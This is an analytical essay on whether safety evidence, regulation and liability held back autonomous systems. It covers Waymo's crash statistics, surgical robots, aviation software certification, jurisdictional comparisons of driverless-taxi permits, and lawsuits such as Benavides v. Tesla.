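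### Why injuries give an answer sooner

American roads have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about 70 times the rate of deaths. By the rule of three, 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show with 95% confidence that a system's injury rate is no higher than that. Waymo's cars have been in enough injury crashes over 271 million miles to measure their rate directly. Waymo's figures imply about 180 such crashes, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,020 that human drivers would have had. Chance typically moves a count of 180 by about 13 in either direction, far too little to explain the difference.

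*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Waymo researchers led by Kristofer Kusano, is the latest peer-reviewed comparison and covers 56.7 million miles. The biggest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions. Waymo's newer figures show the same pattern, with 15 injury crashes of this kind against an expected 404 for human drivers. The reduction is much smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 against an expected 169. A careful driver can avoid running a red light but has less control over being hit from behind. The newsletter Understanding AI reviewed 78 Waymo crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers.

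Teoh and colleagues provide the best check from outside the company. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving self-driving cars. Until 2025 the requirement covered incidents as minor as a scraped undercarriage, whereas human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers removed duplicates and irrelevant incidents, leaving 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024. They then read each crash description and judged that 22% were crashes a reasonable person would or might have reported to the police.

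Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, and nobody died.

The results for smaller groups of crashes are less certain. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, though Waymo had driven little there. Waymo's cars collided with cyclists 19% more often than human drivers did, but there were only three such collisions, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a third of the human rate to almost four times it.

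### Objections to the comparisons

#### Which human drivers?

The average crash rate for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues note that beating this average does not make a car safe, and a passenger might reasonably want to know how Waymo compares with a sober, attentive driver. Waymo replies that nobody records how many miles such drivers drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. Comparable figures for taxi drivers are not public either.

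*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of newer cars, so modern safety features explain little of the difference.

Estimates of the human crash rate also vary widely. Waymo puts it at 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.49. Waymo starts from police records, using a method its own researchers developed in *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2023). It then adds an estimate of unreported injury crashes and gives more weight to the dense districts where its cars mostly drive. Teoh and colleagues do not adjust the human figures, but remove minor incidents from Waymo's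 record. The two methods give reductions in the crash rate of 82% and 81%, which is reassuring because they correct for missing reports in opposite ways.

Waymo's cars often drive with nobody inside. Almost half of the Waymos in the IIHS study's 64 crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to hurt. This probably exaggerates the reduction in injuries but cannot explain all of it. A Waymo's airbags inflate in a serious enough crash whether or not anyone is aboard, and Waymo's rate of crashes in which any vehicle's airbag inflated was also 82% below the human rate.

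#### Which roads?

All these comparisons cover only ordinary streets. Waymo and the IIHS researchers both removed freeways from the human figures, so the comparison is fair for city driving but doesn't show how safe the cars are on high-speed roads. Waymo withdrew from freeways for more than two months in 2026 after safety incidents there. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, by Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, gives human crash rates for freeways, but Waymo says it has too few freeway miles for a comparison.

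The five areas in Waymo's figures also get little snow, unlike Denver, where it opened in September 2026 and where snow is common. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) say the cars use only roads that Waymo has already mapped. These limits matter less for a taxi service that stays on the streets where it collected its data.

#### Which software?

The rule of three assumes a constant rate of harm, but Waymo keeps changing its software. Strictly speaking, each update produces a new driver with no record, and a bad update could affect thousands of cars at once. Waymo combines all its versions because dividing the miles among them would leave too few crashes to analyse. The results have been stable so far. Kusano and colleagues found 80% fewer injury crashes over Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles, and the reduction over 271 million miles is almost the same.

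An average crash rate can still hide a specific fault. Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses with flashing red lights in Atlanta and Austin, which could kill a child. Waymo said it finished installing a software fix on 17 November 2025. But most of the incidents reported to NHTSA happened after that date, and on 6 November 2026 the agency began examining whether the fix had worked, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Waymo reported no collisions in its recall filing, so these incidents would not show up in its crash rate.

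In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to an engineering mailing list, a researcher criticises Kalra and Paddock for considering only a car's mileage. Cars undergo tests and design checks before they go on the road, so the researcher and colleagues ask how much each safe mile adds to the confidence those checks justify. This approach can carry some confidence over from one software version to the next. But the result depends heavily on how much confidence the earlier checks deserve, and the researcher accepts that strong safety claims are still hard to prove.

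#### Whose data?

Waymo supplies the mileage in these comparisons, even in the IIHS study, but the mileage figure would have to be badly wrong to change the conclusion. Waymo's crash rate would equal the human rate only if its cars had driven less than a third of the 50 million miles it reported. Crash reports go to NHTSA, which can investigate missing ones, and Waymo publishes its data for others to check.

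*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the mileage problem by comparing the types of crashes that driverless cars and human drivers have. This method cannot show how often either crashes. But Kusano and colleagues found that driverless cars had especially large reductions in crashes at junctions, which should make junction crashes a smaller share of their total, and the crash reports show this pattern.

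The lack of data is more serious for other companies, which do not publish enough mileage for anyone to calculate their crash rates (IIHS, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Waymo's results are not evidence that Tesla's or Zoox's cars are equally safe.

Even for Waymo, most of the evidence exists only because its cars were already carrying passengers. If a regulator in 2016 had required statistical proof about deaths before allowing any driverless service, no company could have gathered it, although a large test fleet could have gathered such proof about injuries.

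### What eight successful operations show

For surgery, the unit is the operation rather than the mile. If a robot fails in a fraction $p$ of operations, the chance of $n$ successes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the result leaves open:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

SRT-H, the Johns Hopkins robot that clips and cuts the tubes of a pig's gallbladder, succeeded in all eight of its tests. A robot that failed in 31% of operations would have a one-in-twenty chance of succeeding in all eight.

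Counting the 17 tasks in each operation separately does not strengthen the evidence of safety. SRT-H completed 136 tasks, so its failure rate per task could be as high as about 2.2%, and a robot with that rate would fail at least one task in 31% of operations. In the September 2026 test on live rabbits, a learned program completed three of four appendix removals, so its failure rate could be as high as about 75%.

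A surgeon's record is much harder to match. One of the most feared injuries in gallbladder removal is damage to the main bile duct, which can require major repair surgery. Estimates vary, but 0.3% of keyhole operations is typical. By the rule of three, a robot would need about 1,000 operations without such an injury to rule out a higher rate. If the robot halved the rate, researchers would need more than 6,000 operations for an 80% chance of showing any improvement. A randomised trial would need roughly 25,000 patients, because the surgeons' injury rate in the trial would also vary by chance.

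These numbers are large for a surgical trial but feasible, given that the Swedish mammography trial enrolled more than 100,000 women. A supervising surgeon could also stop the robot before it did harm, and researchers could count each intervention as a failure. As of 2026, researchers had not begun counting failures in patients for soft-tissue robots like SRT-H. Operations on organs outside the body, however many, cannot replace patient data because the formula applies only to conditions like those in the test.

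### One failure in a billion flight hours

Aviation regulators set the strictest limit. Any single system failure that could destroy an airliner must be expected no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Regulators derived this limit from the record of earlier jets, which had roughly one serious accident per million hours. About a tenth of those accidents came from faults in the aircraft's systems, or one per ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible failures of this kind and divided that rate equally among them, which gives each a limit of one in a billion hours.

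By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a system has less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours would take 3 billion hours of testing without such a failure. A thousand copies of the system running day and night would need more than 340 years to reach that total. Even if all six of Airbus's test flights with its complete automatic system went perfectly, the results would still be consistent, at the same confidence level, with a failure rate as high as 39% per flight.

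Engineers can show that mechanical and electrical parts meet the limit without testing the whole aircraft for that long. They can measure the failure rate of each independent unit in a reasonable time and multiply the rates. If three such units each fail once in 1,000 hours, all three will fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours.

This does not work for identical copies of a program, because they all contain the same errors. NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli examined the alternatives in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). One alternative is to fix errors found during testing and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. But the errors that remain are rare, and confirming that they are rare enough also takes far too long.

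The other option is to have separate teams write different versions of the program. Suppose each of two versions fails once in 100,000 hours. If their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. If just one failure in 1,000 affects both versions, they will fail together about once in 100 million hours, ten times as often as the rule allows. To check that shared failures are rarer than this, engineers would again need a test too long to run. Butler and Finelli concluded that nobody could establish such low failure rates for software by experiment.

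Regulators therefore judge aviation software mainly by how engineers designed and checked it. Under the usual standard, DO-178C, developers write down what a program must do, trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and test whether the code behaves as intended. For the most critical software, they must also show that their tests exercised every decision in the code and each condition that could change a decision's outcome. This process doesn't measure a failure rate, but it lets an inspector find out why the program does what it does.

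Software that learns from examples fits this process badly. An engineer can require a vision program to "recognise the runway", but cannot write exact rules for what every runway looks like in rain, glare or shadow, which is why developers use a learned program. Its behaviour comes from millions of numbers set during training, and no single number corresponds to a requirement that an inspector could check. Testing every part of the code also proves little, because processing a single image may run nearly all of it. Developers have to rely mostly on how often the program succeeds on test images. To show an error rate of one in a billion, they would need about 3 billion independent images without an error.

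One way round this is to have a simple conventional program monitor the learned one and switch to a fallback if it does something dangerous. The developer then mainly has to prove that the monitor and the fallback work. On today's airliners the fallback can be a pilot, but a pilotless aircraft would need a conventional program instead.

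## Comparisons between jurisdictions: did regulation hold deployment back?

In *What's Taking So Long for Driverless Cars to Go Mainstream?*, a commentary for *Fortune*, the venture capitalist Chopra (2017) forecast that "societal friction" would soon hold back self-driving cars more than technology did. He expected regulators, insurers and worried workers, who can vote, to delay full autonomy for at least a decade.

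His date is holding so far, as no company sells a car that can drive anywhere, and the decade ends in July 2027. Comparing jurisdictions can help show whether he was right about the reason. Places that permitted driverless cars early should have had them well before the others if rules were holding deployment back, but early permission should have made little difference if the cars were not good enough.

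### Places that gave permission early

In August 2015, Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, ordered state agencies to help companies test self-driving cars. In March 2018 he signed a second order that expressly allowed cars with nobody inside, provided they could obey traffic law and stop safely after a failure. Later that month one of Uber's test cars, with an employee at the wheel, killed a pedestrian in Tempe, and Ducey suspended Uber's tests.

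A 2012 California law let companies test autonomous cars with a driver, but the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) did not allow driverless cars until April 2018, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The DMV issues three separate permits. By June 2026, 36 companies held the permit for testing with a driver, but only six had ever received the one for testing without a driver, and three the one for deployment. Taxi companies must also meet separate requirements set by the state's Public Utilities Commission, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

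| Place | Permission for driverless cars | First driverless taxi service for the public |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | March 2018 (tests encouraged from 2015) | October 2020 |
| Texas | September 2017 | About the start of 2023 |
| California | April 2018 | 2022 |
| Florida | July 2019 | January 2026 |
| Germany | July 2021 | None on a large scale |
| Wuhan and Chongqing, China | August 2022 | August 2022 |

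Phoenix had a driverless ride service about two years before San Francisco, so California's permits may have delayed San Francisco's by up to two years. But Phoenix's wide, dry streets were easier to drive on. Texas and Florida are better evidence that permission was not enough to bring a service quickly. Both states let companies run driverless cars without anything like California's permits, yet a service took about five years to arrive in Texas and more than six in Florida. California, with the strictest rules of the four states, now has most of Waymo's rides.

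Texas's 2017 law also covered trucks, but Aurora did not haul freight there without a driver until 2025. California banned driverless vehicles over 10,000 pounds until 28 April 2026. Since nobody had a truck ready to deploy before 2025, the ban probably delayed driverless freight there by about a year.

California's new rules require a company to test for 50,000 miles with a driver and another 50,000 without one before deploying a car, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). For heavy trucks, each stage is 500,000 miles. The company must also submit a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle and the way it operates are safe. The mileage requirement is light, since Waymo's fleet covers 50,000 miles in about three hours, and 20 trucks driving 500 miles a day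 would complete a stage in 50 days.

#### Germany, Britain and China

Germany passed a national law in 2021 that allows level 4 vehicles in regular traffic. A federal agency must approve the vehicle, local authorities must approve its operating area, and a "technical supervisor" must be able to switch it off remotely. Five years later, Waymo was only about to start mapping streets there and testing with drivers at the wheel, according to Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026). The approvals may be slow, but German carmakers had a strong incentive to seek them, and none has opened a large driverless service.

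Britain legislated later, passing the Automated Vehicles Act in May 2024. The government planned to bring it fully into force in the second half of 2027, with small-scale taxi trials from 2026. Waymo and the British company Wayve announced plans for London before the main rules were ready. A lack of legal permission therefore looks closer to being the main obstacle to deployment in Britain than it does in Germany.

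Chinese cities issue permits to individual companies. In August 2022, Wuhan and Chongqing allowed Baidu to charge for fully driverless rides, and the service began immediately. This could mean that the permits were the last obstacle, or that officials waited to issue them until Baidu's cars worked.

Technology probably mattered more than regulation at that stage. Waymo, Cruise and Baidu developed their own software and answered to different authorities, yet all three opened driverless services to the public between October 2020 and August 2022. Regulation alone is unlikely to have produced such similar dates in Arizona, California and central China. More likely, the technology became good enough for a limited service at about that time.

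### How Cruise lost its permits

In August 2023 California's Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise and Waymo to run paid driverless taxis throughout San Francisco at all hours. City officials had objected, citing emergency calls about driverless cars that blocked traffic, sometimes for hours. Within days, Cruise's cars obstructed emergency crews and stalled at junctions, and one collided with a fire engine. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles had formal power only to suspend or revoke a permit, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet.

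On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, threw her into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, then moved off and dragged her 20 feet. Engineers later found that its software had mistaken the crash for a side impact and was trying to pull over. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October and accused the company of misrepresenting the crash. The California Assembly Transportation Committee describes claims that Cruise had paused the video of the crash before the dragging began. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to prosecutors that it had sent federal regulators a false report.

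Regulators ended Cruise's service in California, but Cruise also stopped its driverless cars in Arizona and Texas, where no authority had suspended it. In 2024 it resumed driving in both states with employees at the wheel, but GM closed the business before driverless service restarted there. Waymo kept expanding under the same Californian rules, with permits from the same agencies. The two companies fared differently because of how Cruise's cars behaved and how Cruise dealt with officials.

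Cruise's case also shows how a crude rule can make the consequences of a single fault worse. Under the 2026 regulations, the DMV can order a company to use fewer cars, avoid certain roads or weather, or put a driver back in the vehicle. If it had held those powers in August 2023, it could have restricted Cruise without the company's agreement.

### Where driverless taxis still lack permission

By late 2026 several large American cities were still waiting for a change in the law. In Chicago, people have been driving Waymo's cars since February to map the streets, while a bill for a pilot programme sits in an Illinois House committee (Shepherd 2026, *Waymo cars map Chicago while AV bill stalls*). In Massachusetts, the governor's office dropped a proposal to legalize driverless taxis after unions, including one that represents 70,000 app drivers, opposed it (Wilkins 2026, *Thousands of Angry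 Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*).

In Washington, D.C., a council member tried to win over unions with an autonomous vehicle bill that would have given ride-hailing drivers the right to organize and capped each operator at 200 vehicles (Rogers, 2026, *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize*). The bill failed in committee a week later amid questions about jobs (Collins, 2026, *Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee*).

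New York is the biggest market without a robotaxi service. The mayor, the taxi lobby and unions all oppose Waymo there (Popa, 2026, *New York City has defeated Waymo*). Governor Kathy Hochul supported changing the state's law, but a Waymo-backed group was still campaigning for the change in September (Jefferson, 2026, *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars*). A state can also favor one technology over another. A New Jersey bill would exclude Tesla's camera-only taxis by requiring driverless cars to carry lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light (Popa, 2026, *New Jersey's robotaxi bill could ban Tesla over lidar*).

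Washington is the clearest case of a legal delay, because Waymo announced in 2025 that it would open there in 2026. Chicago is a less clear case. Although Colorado and Michigan had allowed driverless cars since 2017 or earlier, no large American city with regular snow seems to have had a public driverless taxi service before Denver in September 2026. Illinois's law therefore probably did little to delay a service in Chicago before then, at least one that runs all winter.

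Waymo's San Diego launch shows how hard it is to measure regulatory delay. *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that California's Public Utilities Commission approved the company's expansion there in August 2026. Waymo opened about three weeks later, which suggests it had been waiting for approval. But it opened in Tampa at the same time, and Florida requires no such approval, so Waymo may not have been ready in San Diego much earlier.

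Permission has therefore mattered more since about 2022, but mainly in determining which cities get driverless taxis. Bans were not the main limit on their number nationally, because Waymo had yet to fill the cities that allowed them. It had about 4,000 cars in October 2026, and many cities in Texas and Florida still had none. If New York had allowed driverless taxis that month, Waymo would have had to move cars from other cities or wait for new ones. New Yorkers would have gained a service, but the total number of rides nationwide might have risen only slightly.

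### Federal rules and missing steering wheels

American federal law has done little to stop driverless cars with ordinary controls. Carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet NHTSA standards, and the agency acknowledges that its authority over automated driving is limited, according to Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026). Waymo has not needed an exemption because its cars have steering wheels and pedals, as Transport Topics' *Amazon's Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis* notes.

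Zoox's vehicles have no steering wheel or pedals. Zoox told NHTSA that they complied with a reasonable reading of its safety standards, but the agency held that the standards required foot controls, wipers and mirrors. NHTSA exempted the vehicles for demonstrations in August 2025. It published Zoox's request for a commercial exemption that September and granted it ten months later, on 30 July 2026. ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) reports that Zoox still needed state and local approval before it could charge for rides. A safety group objected that Zoox had supplied promises rather than data.

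The wait for the exemption delayed Zoox's paid service but made little difference to the number of driverless taxis, since Zoox had only 105 vehicles on public roads. The exemption may matter more later because it covers only 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*, and Amazon hopes eventually to build 10,000 a year.

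Congress has tried since 2017 to pass a national law on self-driving cars. The House passed the SELF DRIVE Act that year, but the Senate never did. A 2026 bill with the same name would override state laws on these cars and allow vehicles without manual controls, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). A House panel advanced it in February by 12 votes to 11, and Smart Cities Dive (2026) reports that the bill's Democratic co-sponsor withdrew her support and voted no.

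Trucks have caused less disagreement. In May a House committee voted 62–2 for a transport bill that would require makers of driverless trucks to show that their trucks are at least as safe as human-driven ones. As of June, the full House had yet to vote on the bill, and the committee responsible for cars had reached no consensus (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*). A national law that overrode state bans might open cities such as Chicago to driverless vehicles. But the lack of such a law cannot have been the main obstacle for Waymo, which reached half a million rides a week without it.

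### Assistive and autonomous diagnosis

Medicine offers a useful comparison within a single regulator, the FDA, which, as Mousa explains, demands more of autonomous software than of assistive software. The maker of an assistive program mainly has to show that it performs as well as a product already on the market. The maker of an autonomous program must also show that the program will reject any scan it cannot handle, such as a blurred image or one from an unfamiliar scanner. The FDA requires this because, with no doctor checking, a hidden fault could harm thousands of patients before anyone noticed.

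The FDA's route for assistive software is fairly permissive. In 2024, 38% of the programs that reported how many sites supplied their test data had used a single hospital, although accuracy often falls at other hospitals. The FDA has authorized more than a thousand radiology products, mostly by this route, yet many radiologists use none of them, so approval was not the main obstacle to assistive software.

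Regulation may be a bigger obstacle for autonomous software. Mousa notes that retraining a program can also require a new approval, which leaves hospitals with older versions. Since 2024, however, the FDA has let manufacturers agree certain changes with it in advance. Europe provides a partial test of whether American rules are the only obstacle, because it certified ChestLink in 2022 to report on normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. If they were, European hospitals should by now be using such software routinely, but there is little sign that they are.

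#### Mitchell Katz's claim

Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, blamed regulation for holding back AI in radiology. He told a conference panel in March 2026 that "we could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment" if hospitals were ready to take on the regulatory challenge. Rad AI's *Radiologists Aren't Being Replaced by AI* reports that a San Diego radiologist called the remark proof that "confidently uninformed hospital administrators are a danger to patients". Rad AI sells software to radiologists, so it has an interest in keeping them employed.

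Seth, a radiologist who works for Rad AI, gave a fuller reply in *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk*. He quoted Katz without the condition about regulation, which made Katz's claim sound more extreme. He mainly argued that finding an abnormality is only part of the job. A radiologist also has to decide what it means for the patient, given their history and earlier scans, and he said current programs do this poorly. He added that removing the radiologist would leave nobody clearly responsible for an error, and that radiologists' pay is less than 1% of hospitals' operating costs.

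David Lubarsky, another hospital executive on the panel, made the narrower claim that AI reads correctly 99.97% of the time for low-risk patients with an essentially negative scan. That figure could mislead, because nobody knows a scan is negative until someone has read it. In breast screening, where about five women in a thousand have cancer, a program that called every mammogram normal would be right 99.5% of the time and find no cancers. An AI's accuracy on the few abnormal scans therefore matters far more than its overall accuracy.

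Katz was probably wrong about radiologists in general, because no product in regular use can read the full mix of scans a hospital produces, and changing the rules would not create one. His case is stronger for screening mammograms, although replacing an American clinic's only reader with AI would go well beyond what the Swedish trial tested.

### Airliners in Europe and air taxis in China

EASA began by trying to permit flights with one pilot at the controls. Its plan for new rules was to "enable the safe implementation" of these extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO). Only specially certified aircraft would qualify, and they would have to reduce the pilot's workload, cope with more failures by themselves and detect a pilot who had fallen ill. The agency also wanted health screening for pilots and more support from the ground.

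In 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) paused its work on letting airliners fly with only one pilot at the controls, after its research found that nobody could yet show such flights to be safe enough. No regulator has let airlines fly large jets this way, so there is no permissive country to compare with Europe. Countries also do not decide independently, because a long-haul flight crosses several of them and EASA intended to match its rules to those of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency.

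China has gone further with a much smaller aircraft. In October 2023 its regulator certified the EH216-S, EHang's two-seat sightseeing aircraft, to carry passengers with no pilot aboard, and in March 2025 it allowed commercial flights. EHang delivered 216 aircraft of this family in 2024, but it does not appear to publish a count of paying passengers.

The EH216-S is weak evidence about whether EASA is too strict, since a short flight over a chosen area is far easier to make safe than an ocean crossing with 300 people aboard. It is more comparable to American air taxis. Joby and Archer are still waiting for FAA certification, so China's earlier certificate probably brought paid flights forward by a year or two, but only for sightseeing.

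### Strict rules and unproven machines

These comparisons are difficult mainly because regulators respond to the machines, as EASA did with eMCO. Regulators also write many driving rules after faults appear. After driverless cars obstructed emergency officials, California gave those officials the power to order the cars out of an area. ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026) describes a proposal for national standards on the same problem. A place may therefore acquire strict rules because it has many driverless cars.

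A law delays deployment only once a company is ready to operate. A state with no rules against driverless cars may still have none simply because no company has wanted to come. Pope (2026) reports in *Virginia doesn't have driverless cars yet* that the state had none in September 2026 and that its lawmakers expected to take up the subject the following year.

The reasons people give for a restriction help separate the two causes. In Massachusetts, opponents talked mostly about drivers' jobs. Better software would not ease that concern and, if anything, would increase the threat to jobs, so regulation there is a separate obstacle, much as Chopra predicted. However, better equipment could remove EASA's objections to eMCO.

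Comparisons between places also cannot show what would have happened if every place had had strict rules. Waymo learned to operate without drivers in Arizona and later brought that experience to San Francisco. If Arizona had copied California's early rules, driverless service might have started later in both states. The small gap between the two states is evidence only that California's rules caused limited delay while Arizona was open to driverless cars.

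## Courts and insurers: did liability hold deployment back?

A person who sues a driver after an ordinary crash usually has to prove *negligence*, meaning that the driver took less care than a reasonable person would have. A patient who sues a doctor over a missed tumour has to prove much the same thing. If a machine was working alone, there may be no careless person to sue, so the injured person turns to the company that made or operated it. A claim against the maker usually rests on *product liability*, which requires proof that the product was defective, for example because a reasonable design change would have made it safer.

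This shift could make carmakers pay for more crashes even if their cars have fewer. *The Coming Collision Between Autonomous Vehicles and the Liability System* (Marchant and Lindor, 2012) cites a federal study of 5,471 crashes, in which investigators blamed drivers for 5,096 and vehicles for 130. If driverless cars prevented 80% of crashes and their makers had to pay for half of the rest, then of every 100 crashes that happen now, 20 would remain and makers would pay for ten, compared with two or three today.

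Insurers also worry that every car in a fleet runs the same software. If an insurer covers 10,000 drivers who each have a 1% chance of a claim in a given year, it can expect about 100 claims and will rarely see fewer than 80 or more than 120. If it instead covers 10,000 copies of a program, with a 1% chance each year of a fault that makes every copy harm someone, the average is still 100 claims a year, but a bad year would bring 10,000. The insurer would need far larger reserves to survive that year.

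A company that notices a fault can limit such losses by withdrawing its machines, as Waymo did on freeways in 2026. But a cancer missed by a diagnostic program may not be discovered for years, and by then the program could have missed many more.

### The forecast that lawsuits would block driverless cars

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, and Rachel Lindor warned in 2012 that liability might be "a barrier that blocks the introduction" of driverless cars. They gave no date, and their forecast applied only if the cars failed fairly often and juries gave manufacturers little credit for making driving safer overall.

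Marchant and Lindor expected juries to give little credit to a car for being safer than a human driver, because jurors judging its design have to decide whether a better version of the same car would have avoided the crash. After a crash, an expert witness can nearly always describe a small software change that would have prevented it, and the cost of that change will look trivial beside a death.

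GM had already tried the argument about overall safety in the 1990s, when people sued over pickup trucks whose side-mounted fuel tanks could catch fire. GM replied that the trucks were as safe overall as most other vehicles. A Georgia jury still awarded $101 million in punitive damages, though an appeals court overturned the verdict.

Congress limited the liability of vaccine makers in 1986 and of small-plane makers in 1994, and Marchant and Lindor thought makers of driverless cars might need similar protection. John Villasenor, writing for the think tank Brookings in 2014, forecast that the legal system could deal with liability without delaying the cars.

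Villasenor has been closer to the truth about driverless taxis. Congress has passed no such protection for driverless cars, yet Waymo runs a large service. Marchant still held his view in April 2020, when he and Bazzi, in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*, called manufacturers' fear of liability one of the greatest roadblocks to faster deployment. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public six months later.

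### Crashes that led to prosecutions and lawsuits

After an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe in March 2018, prosecutors charged the backup driver, Rafaela Vasquez, and not the company. The car's lidar reportedly detected Herzberg six seconds before the crash, early enough for the car to stop, according to Marchant and Bazzi. But Uber had disabled the automatic braking, and Vasquez was reportedly watching a television show on a phone.

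Uber settled with Herzberg's relatives within two weeks. A year later an Arizona prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company (KPBS, 2019). She came from a neighbouring county because Tempe's own county had a possible conflict of interest, and she left prosecutors there to decide whether to charge Vasquez, the backup driver (Los Angeles Times, 2019). They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, but Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023).

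Companies have also paid people whose claims looked weak. In December 2017 a motorcyclist collided with a self-driving car from GM's subsidiary Cruise in San Francisco. In their report, the police blamed him alone, but GM settled on terms that his lawyer called satisfactory. Marchant and Bazzi suggest that GM may have feared bad publicity or a hostile jury.

Compensation for even a serious injury was small compared with the cost of developing the cars. Cruise reportedly paid $8 million to $12 million to the pedestrian whom one of its cars dragged in 2023, while GM had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise.

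#### *Benavides v. Tesla*

The best-known verdict so far concerns a car with a human driver. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot is a level 2 system, so McGee was supposed to watch the road. He bent down to look for a phone he had dropped, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, as they stood beside the SUV.

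In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a crash involving Autopilot, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. The plaintiffs had argued that the car should have blocked Autopilot on the kind of road where the crash happened, used a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and braked for obstacles outside its lane.

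Tesla has appealed. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), business groups including an insurers' trade group argue that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features. The groups add that braking for objects outside the lane could cause other crashes, and that companies will stop offering new safety features if these expose them to verdicts like this one. The Washington Legal Foundation argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that the punitive award has no legal basis because the jury held the driver primarily responsible.

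Tesla's own marketing weakens its case. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes a staged 2016 video in which Tesla told viewers that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. Tesla should have expected that some drivers would stop paying attention after seeing such advertising.

The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and the appeal was still pending in August, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026). Electrek reports that a Florida bill to limit manufacturers' liability for driver-assistance systems died in committee in March.

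The verdict came too late to explain any delay in the 2010s, but it does show that keeping a human in charge reduces a manufacturer's liability without removing it. If the verdict survives the appeal, selling level 2 systems will look riskier than manufacturers had assumed.

### Who pays when nobody is driving

In October 2015 Volvo's chief executive, Håkan Samuelsson, promised that the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was in autonomous mode. Ten years later Volvo still didn't sell a car that could drive without supervision. Volvo would owe nothing under the promise until it had such a car, but the promise suggests that something other than uncertainty about who would pay held the company back.

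Mercedes-Benz made a similar promise about a car people could buy. When it introduced its level 3 system in 2022, it said it would take responsibility for crashes the system caused, as long as the driver had followed the rules, such as taking over on request. The system initially worked only up to 60 kilometres per hour, which also limited what Mercedes might have to pay.

Waymo operates its own taxis, so it cannot blame a customer for poor maintenance or for ignoring a request to take over. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to show that they can pay $5 million in damages, using insurance, a bond or their own money. The 36 companies with testing permits in June 2026 all met that requirement, so cover was available at least for tests with a driver. In 2017 Waymo also arranged insurance for its passengers' medical costs and lost property through the start-up Trov, with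 backing from the reinsurer Munich Re.

Waymo doesn't publish the terms of its main liability insurance, but its parent, Alphabet, could pay most claims itself. Alphabet made about $100 billion in profit in 2024, so a judgment the size of the one against Tesla would cost it less than a day's profit. Waymo's low rate of injury claims also makes it easier to insure.

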